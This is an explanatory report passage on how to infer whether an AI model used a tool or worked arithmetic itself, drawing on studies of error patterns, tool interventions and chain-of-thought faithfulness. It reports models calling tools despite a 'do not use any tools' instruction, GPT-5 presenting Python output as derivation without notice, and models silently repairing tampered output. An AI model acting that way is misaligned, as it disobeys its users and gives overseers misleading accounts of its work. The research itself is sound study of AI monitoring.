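The length of hidden reasoning is also hard to predict, so a suspicious count is difficult to spot. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how much the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 would write. On the most predictable of four datasets, fewer than a third of the predictions came within 25% of the true length.

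Customers also have to trust the provider's count of hidden tokens. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a system in which the provider commits to fingerprints of those tokens and an independent auditor checks a sample of them. In the paper's own tests, the system detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such audits cannot establish the true number of tokens when the provider supplies the evidence.

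Tool calls can also affect the usage figures, because each result adds input tokens. For one multiplication, though, the increase could be only a few dozen tokens, and a customer who doesn't know what else the provider adds to the input couldn't tell whether Python caused it.

A separate charge for running code would be better evidence, although it would show only that code ran, not what it did. Many bills are less detailed. Sun and colleagues cite Manus, an agent service that sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. They note that users of such services can rarely work out what a task cost, let alone which tools it involved.

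Response time is the weakest of these clues. Starting Python takes time, but so does a long chain of thought, and a busy server can delay any answer. Software can also be much slower on its first run. Maxwell's checker took 922 milliseconds to load but typically only 18 to check an answer once running. Someone who timed a single response couldn't tell a delay like that from a tool call.

A developer might learn more by asking hundreds of similar questions with the Python tool switched on, then off, and comparing the response times. Even a clear difference would describe only the typical case, so it wouldn't show how the model reached any one answer.

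### Can outsiders check a "no tools" score?

When a developer tests its own model and publishes a benchmark score labeled "no tools", readers see the label but not the log of tool calls. To check the label, they would need the model's response to every question and some assurance that the log was complete.

Customers can repeat a test through the provider's interface without offering the model any tools. A similar score makes the label more credible, but the model still runs on the provider's servers, so customers have to trust the provider not to run a tool without reporting it. A different score wouldn't prove the label false, because the developer may have used a higher effort setting or different instructions.

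Academic benchmarks can be easier to check. Mo and colleagues released their code, their tasks and a fixed set of tools that other researchers can run. They also published their instructions for the model that judged the results, which was to fail any agent that supplied information from its own knowledge instead of getting it from a tool. A success is therefore supposed to mean that the agent used its tools, not just that it had access to them. The judge doesn't apply the rule perfectly, as it agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time.

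Published transcripts are most useful when they are complete. Iyer released a list of the calls each model made, with a label for the type of error, so readers can check the labels. The release doesn't include the providers' original responses, so a reader who wants to verify that the models made those calls has to run the experiment again.

With an open-weight model, outsiders can avoid these problems by running the benchmark themselves on a disconnected computer with no tools.

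## Accuracy and error patterns as clues to the method

A long exact answer used to be a good sign that a model had called a calculator. In 2024, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* reported that even GPT-4, then the leading model, had trouble with long multiplications, so a model that got every digit of a nine-digit product right had probably used a calculator. The strongest models can now get such products right without one, so a correct answer reveals much less about the method, although a wrong answer can still be informative.

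### How well models do long arithmetic today

Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad with ten other models in October 2026. Each model received the same 220 problems, with 20 sums at each of five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits and 20 products at each of six lengths from 2 to 20 digits. The prompt asked for the exact integer. With reasoning switched on, a model could write up to 32,768 tokens, including its hidden working, and a reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

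| Model | All problems (of 220) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | 20-digit products (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 199 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no chain of thought | 23 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits and got every product right.

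The paper's methods section doesn't mention tools, or any check that none ran. The three models probably had none, because Mohsenvand called them through their companies' APIs, where the developer chooses the tools. The failures also fit this explanation. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens on eight of the 1,000-digit sums, which is more likely with long written working than with a short Python call. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit but gave wrong sums, with 1 to 637 incorrect digits. Python would have added the numbers correctly, although a model can miscopy digits when it enters the numbers or reports the result.

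The comparison is therefore good evidence that the leading models can do long arithmetic without a calculator, but not that they can do it without written working, since all three could write a hidden chain of thought.

### How much a correct answer changes the odds

Forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

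Suppose a calculator is always right. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 217 of 220 problems, apparently without one, so for a correct answer to a problem from the same mix:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (217/220) = 220/217 ≈ 1.01

For a leading model, this clue is almost worthless, since it raises a starting probability of 50% that the model called a tool to only 50.3%. It is fairly strong for a small model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B without a chain of thought, where the ratio is 220/23, or about 9.6, and the probability rises from 50% to about 91%.

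The ratio also depends on the problem. A correct 1,000-digit sum from Gemini 4 Argon gives a ratio of 20/9, or about 2.2, but a correct 20-digit product gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence at all. GPT-6.1 Sol got all 40 products of four-digit and six-digit numbers right, and these are the closest in size to 74,829 × 6,153. If it answers 460,422,837, that tells us essentially nothing about whether it used a tool. (These ratios are rough. A model that is right 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in 20.)

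A model with access to a tool can still give a wrong answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a code execution tool and asked it to add numbers of up to 100 digits. It made some errors because it sometimes didn't call the tool and sometimes miscopied the result. If a model with a tool were right 98% of the time, the ratio against GPT-6.1 Sol would be 0.98 ÷ 0.986, or about 0.99. A correct answer would then be very slight evidence that the model had not used a tool.

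The 217 correct answers may also have come from several methods, such as column multiplication and unwritten computation, and the ratio doesn't show which method produced which answer. A single correct answer is therefore rarely enough to tell which method the model used.

### Slipped carries and missing lines

Wrong answers are often more useful than correct ones for identifying the method, because different methods tend to produce different errors. Here are four wrong answers to 74,829 × 6,153. Their likely causes are inferred from the arithmetic, and studies of real models support some of these inferences better than others.

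| Wrong answer | How it differs from 460,422,837 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 460,322,837 | Exactly 100,000 too low | A slipped carry or a miswritten digit |
| 456,681,387 | Exactly 3,741,450 too low | A missing line, 74,829 × 50 |
| 460,418,237 | Right at both ends, wrong in the middle | Unwritten computation |
| 460,810,476 | Exact product of 74,892 and 6,153 | An exact method applied to a miscopied number |

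When someone adds up the four lines of the column multiplication, the ten-thousands column comes to 22, so they should carry 2. If they carry 1 instead, they get 460,322,837.

There is good evidence that models make carrying errors when they add. Bie and colleagues gave several models 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and looked at the first wrong digit in each answer. Many errors came from columns that only just reached 10 or only just fell short. For example, in 4,738 + 2,265 = 7,003, the hundreds column is 7 + 2 plus a carried 1, which makes exactly 10. A model that fails to carry the 1 into the thousands column writes 6,003. Models also commonly misaligned the numbers, shifting one sideways before adding. Together, these two types of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

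*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a mathematical model of carrying errors. The thousands digit of 4,738 + 2,265 depends on whether 738 + 265 = 1,003 reaches 1,000, or, dividing by 1,000, whether 1.003 reaches 1. If the network represents 1.003 only approximately, a little noise can push the value below 1, and the carry is lost. When the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of this is Q(0.003/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.01, the network loses the carry 38% of the time. If the total were 1.5, it would almost never do so. Someone adding on paper has no reason to find a column that adds up to 10 harder than one that adds up to 15, so a cluster of errors near the boundary suggests that the network worked out the carry approximately.

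This noise model doesn't fit multiplication neatly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 products, the largest three digits by four. Each prompt contained only the multiplication and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for working. On two-digit products, the noise model predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line did.

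The researchers found a different pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Further left, most wrong digits were off by one, including 85% of those in the hundred-thousands column. The hundred-thousands digit is also off by one in 460,322,837, so an error in unwritten computation could explain that answer as well as a mistake in a written carry could. The comparison is loose because that column was near the front of the answers in the study but is in the middle of this one. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show the parity pattern, so it isn't a general sign of unwritten computation.

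Leaving out a line of the written working is a more distinctive error. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) trained two Qwen models to follow particular written methods, then examined the mistakes this training introduced. They found 20 cases in which a model had left out an intermediate product and none in which it had dropped a carry. The answer 456,681,387 for 74,829 × 6,153 is too low by 3,741,450, which is the intermediate product 74,829 × 50. A calculator has no written line to leave out, and an estimate would be very unlikely to miss by exactly that amount, so the answer is good evidence of a procedure with intermediate products.

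### Wrong digits in the middle

Some digits of a product are harder to find than others. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a method that works one column at a time. For each column, it adds up the products of all the digit pairs that belong there, adds the carry, keeps the last digit and carries the rest.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
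| Units | 27 | 0 | 27 | 7 |
| Tens | 45 + 6 | 2 | 53 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 10 + 24 | 5 | 48 | 8 |
| Thousands | 54 + 2 + 40 + 12 | 4 | 112 | 2 |
| Ten-thousands | 12 + 8 + 20 + 21 | 11 | 72 | 2 |
| Hundred-thousands | 48 + 4 + 35 | 7 | 94 | 4 |
| Millions | 24 + 7 | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Ten-millions | 42 | 4 | 46 | 46 |

The units digit depends only on 9 × 3. The thousands digit depends on ten products, including those that contribute to the carry into it. The leading digits also depend on carries, but an approximate calculation often gets them right.

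Several training studies found the predicted pattern. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. When the numbers had separators between their digits, the model learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. Without separators, it never learned the middle ones. In *Why Can’t Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, models trained in the standard way also got stuck on the middle digits. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found that accuracy was high at both ends of the answer and low in between.

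But a model that computes without writing out the steps doesn't always get the last digit right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested two Llama 2 models on 592 × 392 = 232,064 without a chain of thought. Both models confidently predicted the first digit but failed on the last, which requires only 2 × 2.

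A written procedure can also get the middle digits wrong, because there are more products to add there and the carries are larger. The size of the error helps identify the method. One slip explains 460,322,837, but 460,418,237 has three wrong digits and is 4,600 too low, which would probably take several slips. Unwritten computation is therefore the better guess for the second answer, though far from certain.

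### Exact answers to the wrong question

The answer 460,810,476 is exactly 74,892 × 6,153, the original problem with the 2 and the 9 swapped in the first number, though it looks like another near miss. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because swapping two neighboring digits in either number can produce at most seven of the roughly nine million whole numbers within 1% of the right answer.

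If a log shows a tool call with the same swap, the answer almost certainly came from the tool. Without a log, the error suggests only that the method was exact, because careful column multiplication with the wrong number would give the same product.

Models sometimes give tools the wrong numbers. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of decimals, each about 28 digits long, into Python code. The models copied the whole list correctly in 41% of runs when it had 100 numbers. They never did when it had 300, partly because many outputs stopped early or contained none of the numbers.

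Copying two short numbers is much easier. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked nine models' answers to word problems for miscopied numbers. Even with the largest numbers, no model made this mistake in more than 4 of 100 sampled answers, and GPT-4o never did.

A copying error can also look like a misaligned sum. If a model adding 555,555 and 123,456 drops the last digit of the first number when it calls Python, Python returns 55,555 + 123,456 = 179,011, which Bie and colleagues' test would count as misalignment. Their results show that models often shift numbers by whole tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which process digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models, which appear to process digits one at a time, typically shifted it by one. A shift of three places therefore suggests that the model mishandled a token,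 but it could have done so while copying the number into a tool.

### Rounding errors from software

Some software makes characteristic rounding errors. Many programs store numbers in double-precision floating-point format, which keeps 53 binary digits. This format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992), but it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

The same thing happens with large products. The exact value of 94,906,267 × 94,906,267 is 9,007,199,515,875,289, but floating-point software returns 9,007,199,515,875,288. The last digit is wrong because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. If a model gave this answer, with only the last digit wrong, it probably took the number from software. This is an inference from how the format works, and it would be weaker for 2⁵³ + 1, because that number is a standard example in programming guides and a model could recall it.

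The absence of rounding errors doesn't show whether an answer came from a tool. The product 460,422,837 is far below 2⁵³, so floating-point software computes it exactly. Python also stores whole numbers exactly at any length that fits in memory, so `print(94906267 * 94906267)` gives the correct last digit.

### How accuracy falls as problems get harder

A calculator is as reliable on 89 × 67 as on 40 × 20. If a model's accuracy falls steadily as the digits become harder to multiply, the model is probably doing at least some of the calculation itself.

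Balter and colleagues measured this in April 2026 using 10,000 multiplications presented as text, images and, where possible, audio. They scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, this "arithmetic load" is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 74,829 × 6,153 it is 9 × 9 = 81.

| Model, with typed digits | Load at which accuracy falls to 50% |
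|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 |

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.4 with typed digits, the probability of a correct answer at load *C* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−11.08 + 0.161*C*)).

This gives an accuracy of nearly 100% for 47 × 36 but only about 12% for a problem with the same load as 74,829 × 6,153. If GPT-5.4 had answered that problem correctly under the conditions of this test, that would have been fairly good evidence that it used some other method.

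Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, for example when multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each set of problems, while the others took minutes. It probably wrote out much more working, which would explain these differences.

Carries also affect accuracy, but less consistently. Balter and colleagues found that counting the carries in each problem predicted accuracy only slightly better than their simple load score. Bolton and colleagues found that small models did best on products with no carries, such as 40 × 22, and generally worst on those with many, such as 99 × 55. In an older study of addition, *Tokenization counts* (2024), the number of carries made no clear difference. On one class of problems, the model always got the fourth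 digit wrong, which the study traced to how it split numbers into tokens.

Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which procedure two Qwen models favored. They gave each model a multiplication followed by an opening line that described one of three methods: column multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then adjusting. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each line with that of a neutral opening. Splitting, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, scored best in both models.

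This doesn't establish that the models multiply by splitting. For the smaller model, the three methods scored almost the same on typed problems, and for the larger one, all three scored worse than the neutral opening. The researchers designed each problem to suit one of the methods, but the top-scoring method matched the intended one only 28.5% to 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the test doesn't directly show which algorithm the model uses internally.

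Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for clues in the shape of the accuracy curve. They assume that small errors in the network's attention build up as a problem gets longer, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which errors can push the answer. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

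accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the problem. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks the researchers tried, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was using different procedures for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed sequence of steps, its accuracy matched the formula. This supports their explanation, although the new instructions also changed how the model wrote its working. An irregular accuracy curve may therefore be a sign of mixed methods. A smooth curve does little to identify the method a model used, since the formula also fitted tasks as different as reversing a list and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

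### Choosing test problems

The first requirement is fresh random numbers, so that the model is unlikely to recall the answer. For example, 74,829 × 6,153 is now a poor choice because Mohsenvand's paper uses it as an illustration, and models trained after October 2026 may have seen it.

Varying features that make no difference to a calculator also helps. For example, 80,000 × 6,000 has as many digits as 74,829 × 6,153, but its load is only 18. A model that does much better on numbers with many zeros is probably not relying on a calculator. Varying how numbers line up with token boundaries can provide similar evidence. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which matches its three-digit tokens.

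The problems should get longer until the model starts to fail without a tool, because until then a correct answer is little evidence of the method. For the leading models, 20-digit products are still too easy. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers is hard enough, but a model using a tool must copy 2,000 digits into it and 1,000 digits back out. Longer products would require less copying for the same amount of calculation.

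A model's score on many problems is better evidence of whether it used a tool than a single answer is. If GPT-6.1 Sol's true accuracy without a tool is 217 out of 220, and its errors are independent, it would answer 220 new problems of the same kind without a mistake only about 5% of the time. A perfect score would therefore favor an always-correct tool over no tool by about 20 to 1, while a single correct answer would favor it by only 1.01 to 1.

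The tester has to count every attempt, including the failures. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small reasoning model, R1-7B, solved none of a set of four-digit multiplications in base 7 on its first try. With 32 tries per problem, it solved 26% of the problems at least once. Someone who saw only the successful replies could easily conclude that the model had a reliable method.

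## Experiments that remove the tool or change the written steps

An experiment changes the tool or the written steps and checks whether the answer changes too. If Python supplied 460,422,837, removing Python or making it return another number should affect the answer. If the model added the lines of a column multiplication, changing one of those lines should change the total.

Researchers call a deliberate change to the tool or the written steps an intervention. Removing a tool shows whether the model can manage without it, but not whether the model was using it. A model that had been using the tool might still get the same answer by multiplying in writing. Altering the tool's result can show whether the model relies on it. If the experimenter changes Python's output to 460,242,837 and that number turns up in the answer, the model almost certainly took it from Python.

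Both methods require running the model again, so they show how it tends to work under the test conditions but can't establish how it reached an earlier answer.

### Turning the tool off

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool for running Python. The tests used 1,000 of the 1,679 problems in the paper's benchmark, PyMath. GPT-5 selected the benchmark's problems, keeping those it judged Python would help with but couldn't solve alone, so a bare multiplication such as 74,829 × 6,153 wouldn't qualify.

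| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% |

Python raised o4-mini's accuracy by 19.3 points, but the average gain was only 5.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with it.

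The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how often a model used the tool. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, but its accuracy rose by only 12.5 points because it could already solve some problems without Python and still failed many others with it. A test like this would reveal almost nothing about how GPT-6.1 Sol multiplies 74,829 by 6,153, since that model gets products of this size right with or without the tool.

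The change in the type of error is more informative. The researchers had GPT-5 check the working in solutions that reached the right answer. With Python available, fewer solutions contained mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, as you would expect if Python had done the calculations. But in nearly every model, more solutions contained unjustified leaps, unsupported assumptions or an unsound strategy.

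### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern tool-induced myopia, meaning that a model with a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In one of their examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the set from 6 to 11 by algebra, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then ran a Python script that tried every pairing up to some limit and found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. These three sets are the full answer, but the model's only argument that there were no others was that the search hadn't found any, and a proof would have to rule out all larger numbers.

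Running code for a precise calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary derivation.

Solutions from less capable models often marked the switch to code with phrases such as "one numerically finds", but GPT-5's solutions tended to replace a derivation with the code's output without any such notice. Someone who read only the written solution could therefore mistake a result from Python for one that the model had worked out.

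The evidence that Python made the reasoning worse is mixed. When GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without Python, it rated the ones without Python better 52.4% of the time on average, but it favored the ones with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Solutions with Python left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those without, though this measure also counts steps as missing when a solution uses a different valid proof. Reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose, but the researchers didn't control that number, and harder problems could have led to both more calls and worse reasoning.

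Two of the researchers also read 10 solutions from each model that their automated measures had flagged as the most suspicious. They found myopia in 54.3% of these solutions, but the rate across all solutions is probably much lower.

### Calls that the model didn't need

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models call tools only when they need them. It has 18 types of task, including a calculator task with three levels of difficulty.

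| Level | Numbers in the calculator task | Example | Accuracy without tools, all 18 types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 to 40 | 20 + 20 | 69.4% |
| Medium | 80 to 900 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | 54.4% |
| Hard | 10⁹ to 10¹² | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 | 15.5% |

The accuracy figures are averages for six open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They combine arithmetic with other tasks, including tracing code and answering questions about invented facts, which a model can only answer correctly by looking the facts up. The leading models could probably solve even the hard calculator problems easily if they were allowed to write out their working.

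With no special instructions, the models often called tools they didn't need. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. A model might send 20 + 20 to a calculator but give the same answer without it. Unchanged accuracy after the tool is removed is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

A model may still call a tool after being told not to. In one test, the prompt included the instruction "do not use any tools", but the tools remained available. Llama-3.1-8B made 639 calls on 450 three-step tasks, down from 1,005 without the instruction. To prevent this, a tester has to leave the tool out of the request or disable it in the runtime.

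The researchers then trained a probe to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would fail without a tool. They had each model attempt the tasks without tools, and recorded which ones it got wrong and its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. The probe learned from 900 examples to predict failure from that activity.

On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on three of the five task types in a category worked about as well across all five, which suggests that they picked up something more general as well as the type of task. Recognizing the type alone could be enough for a probe to do fairly well, since a question about an invented fact always needs a lookup.

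The probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, but a model can call one without needing it. The prediction can still help show how the model got its answer. If the probe indicates that the model would probably get 74,829 × 6,153 wrong without a tool, and the model gets it right, it is more likely to have called one.

Sun and colleagues also used the probe to change what the models did. When the probe predicted that a model didn't need a tool, they began the model's reply with a sentence saying that it could solve the problem directly. Otherwise, they began the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, so the models had not needed many of those calls.

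### Changing what the tool returns

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a test in which models solve school-level word problems with a calculator that has a 15% chance of returning a wrong result on each call. The prompt tells the model to use the calculator for arithmetic but doesn't warn that it may be wrong. To create a wrong result, the test program changes a whole number by 1 or 2 or swaps two neighboring digits, and it shifts any other number by 5%. It records both the true result and the false one, so a tester can see which one the model's answer follows.

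The false result has to be hard to spot. The true product of 74,829 and 6,153 is 460,422,837, and a good false result is 460,242,837, which swaps a 4 and a 2 in the middle. Its first three digits and its last digit are right. Its digits also have the same sum as those of the true product, so it passes "casting out nines", a traditional check on multiplication. The number 460,422,838 would be a poor choice because its last digit is clearly wrong.

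If the model answers 460,242,837, it used the calculator's result. If it answers 460,422,837, it may have ignored the calculator from the start, or it may have checked the result, found the error and rejected a number it would normally have used.

The tester also has to control the tool. A developer can control a calculator tool they run themselves, but not a Python tool that runs on the provider's servers.

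### When the model ignores a correct result

A model can also ignore a correct result from a tool. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open-weight models trained to run Python while solving mathematics problems. In one example, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. Python returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

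The researchers left the tool results unchanged and had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the tool, and in more than half of the conflicts the final answer followed the model's reasoning. For every combination of four models and four sets of problems, the tool had returned the correct result in at least 15% of the wrong answers.

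These percentages are shares of the wrong answers. If a model gets 55% of problems right, 15% of its errors is about 7% of all its answers.

"Ignored" may also be too strong for some of these cases. The reviewing model had to judge whether the code had returned the correct result, but not why the final answer differed, so the count may include results that the tested model miscopied. The prompts could also have had an effect. The instructions for one family of models, SimpleTIR, included the words "you can choose to believe or not believe it" about the tool's result.

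Xu and colleagues then tried to make the models use the tool's results more sensibly. Their method measures how confident the model was when it wrote the code. It takes the probability of the most likely token at each of the *n* positions in the code and calculates the geometric mean:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If *C* is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's working telling the model to believe the result. If *C* is lower, the software adds one telling the model to consider improving the code or rethinking its approach. For example, if a piece of code had four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80, *C* would be about 0.94 and the model would get the second sentence.

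This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model, and reduced the share of errors in which the model had ignored a correct result. A single sentence in the working can therefore affect whether the model uses a tool's result in its answer, and a log of tool calls wouldn't record that sentence.

### Changing a written step

A tester can check whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose the model writes out the column multiplication for 74,829 × 6,153, and the tester changes the line for 74,829 × 50 from 3,741,450 to 3,741,540. If the model uses that line, its total should be 90 too high, at 460,422,927.

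An early study of this kind, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024; "CoT" means chain of thought), found that models use their written steps. The researchers gave models small puzzles such as *A* = 2 + *B*, *B* = 1 + 3, what is *A*? The model writes *B* = 4, then *A* = 2 + 4, then *A* = 6.

The researchers changed the network's internal activity instead of the text:

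1. They ran the model on a different puzzle, such as *A* = 1 + *B*, *B* = 2 + 4, where the answer is 7, and saved its internal activity.
2. They ran it on the original puzzle and replaced the activity for one equation, in a group of four layers, with the saved activity.
3. They kept the rest of the written working fixed and checked whether the model now answered 7 instead of 6.

The intervention counted as a success if the answer switched to that of the other puzzle. The success rate, measured on 2,000 puzzles, varied with the equation and the group of layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer depended strongly on the written working, while replacing the activity for the original question had little effect.

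The model also seemed to read its earlier results instead of recalculating them. When it wrote the 4 in *A* = 2 + 4, replacing the activity for *B* = 4 changed the number it wrote, but replacing the activity for the calculation *B* = 1 + 3 did not. The pattern was broadly similar in the other models, though outside the Qwen family the original question weakly influenced the intermediate results. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the written steps faithfully recorded how the models reached their answers.

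### When the edit changes the model's method

A study from Brown University complicates that conclusion. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model's working contains these steps:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed a number in the text and looked at what the model wrote next. For example, if they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on that number should write 641 instead of 541. They tested five steps in 256 sums, and on average the model followed the change 39.3% of the time.

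In another test, the model continued freely after a change to its written steps. It reached the correct sum in 58 of 60 hand-labeled examples. In 44 of those, it openly corrected the error. In 6, it added an extra step that canceled the error out, and in 8, it carried on with the wrong numbers but still gave the right sum. The open corrections show that the model was taking account of the written steps, even though the final answers alone might suggest that the steps made no difference.

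The researchers suspected that the edit itself had changed how the model worked. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which describe how much the network draws on each earlier token, while it solved 20 other sums with no edits. They then forced the network to use these patterns on the edited sums. As a control, they did the same with patterns from edited sums. The results below are for the step that should give 541.

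| What the researchers changed | How often the model followed the change |
|---|---|
| The first 511 only | 9.4% |
| The second 511 only | 21.1% |
| The second 511, with attention patterns from edited sums | 14.7% |
| The second 511, with attention patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |

With its normal attention patterns, the model usually relied on the written number. When the two copies disagreed, it mostly got the result elsewhere, probably by recalculating it from the original question. Editing only one copy therefore makes the model look less dependent on its written steps than it normally is.

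The 73.3% is also an imperfect measure of normal behavior. At a later step, where the model only had to copy the final sum, forcing the attention patterns made it follow the edit less often. Kang and colleagues think forcing the patterns may damage the network's usual processing.

Other models also react to edits. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports altering the output of 19 models while each was writing an answer. In every model, the text after the change became less predictable to the model itself, a sign that the change had registered. The models usually went off course or repaired the damage without comment, and they almost never reported the tampering.

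### What would settle the disagreement

The two arithmetic studies reach different conclusions about whether written steps are a faithful record, but their results may be compatible. Kudo and colleagues changed the model's internal activity and kept the text fixed, so the model had no chance to write a correction. Kang and colleagues edited the text, which left a visible contradiction. When they removed the contradiction by changing both copies, the model followed the change every time, as expected from the earlier study. They also found much higher rates of following the change when they altered internal activity in the middle layers, which is closer to Kudo and colleagues' method.

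The choice of task probably matters too. Kang and colleagues deliberately chose sums that the model might be able to do without writing anything, so it may have had another way to get the answer when a step looked wrong. It might not have one for a harder problem. The result may also depend on the model, since a small DeepSeek reasoning model followed the edits much more often than gpt-oss-20b did.

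A better comparison would run both kinds of intervention on the same models and problems, change every copy of a number consistently, and make the problems harder until the models couldn't answer without written steps. If the models then followed nearly all the consistent edits but still resisted edits to a single copy, both studies' findings would be correct for what they measured. If the models ignored even consistent edits on problems they couldn't solve without writing, the written steps would be much less reliable evidence of how the models got their answers.

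For now, if editing a written step changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the step in that run. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Outsiders can run this test thoroughly only on open-weight models, because they can't edit a closed model's hidden chain of thought.

### Forbidding written steps

The remaining design isolates unwritten computation, recall and estimation by giving the model no tools and no room to write anything before its answer.

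Kudo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step puzzles with and without written steps. The model got 77.8% right when it answered immediately and 99.5% when it first wrote down the intermediate result. Although it could solve most of the puzzles without writing, its answers depended on the written steps when it did write them. Testing a model without written steps therefore doesn't show how it reaches its answers when it is free to use them.

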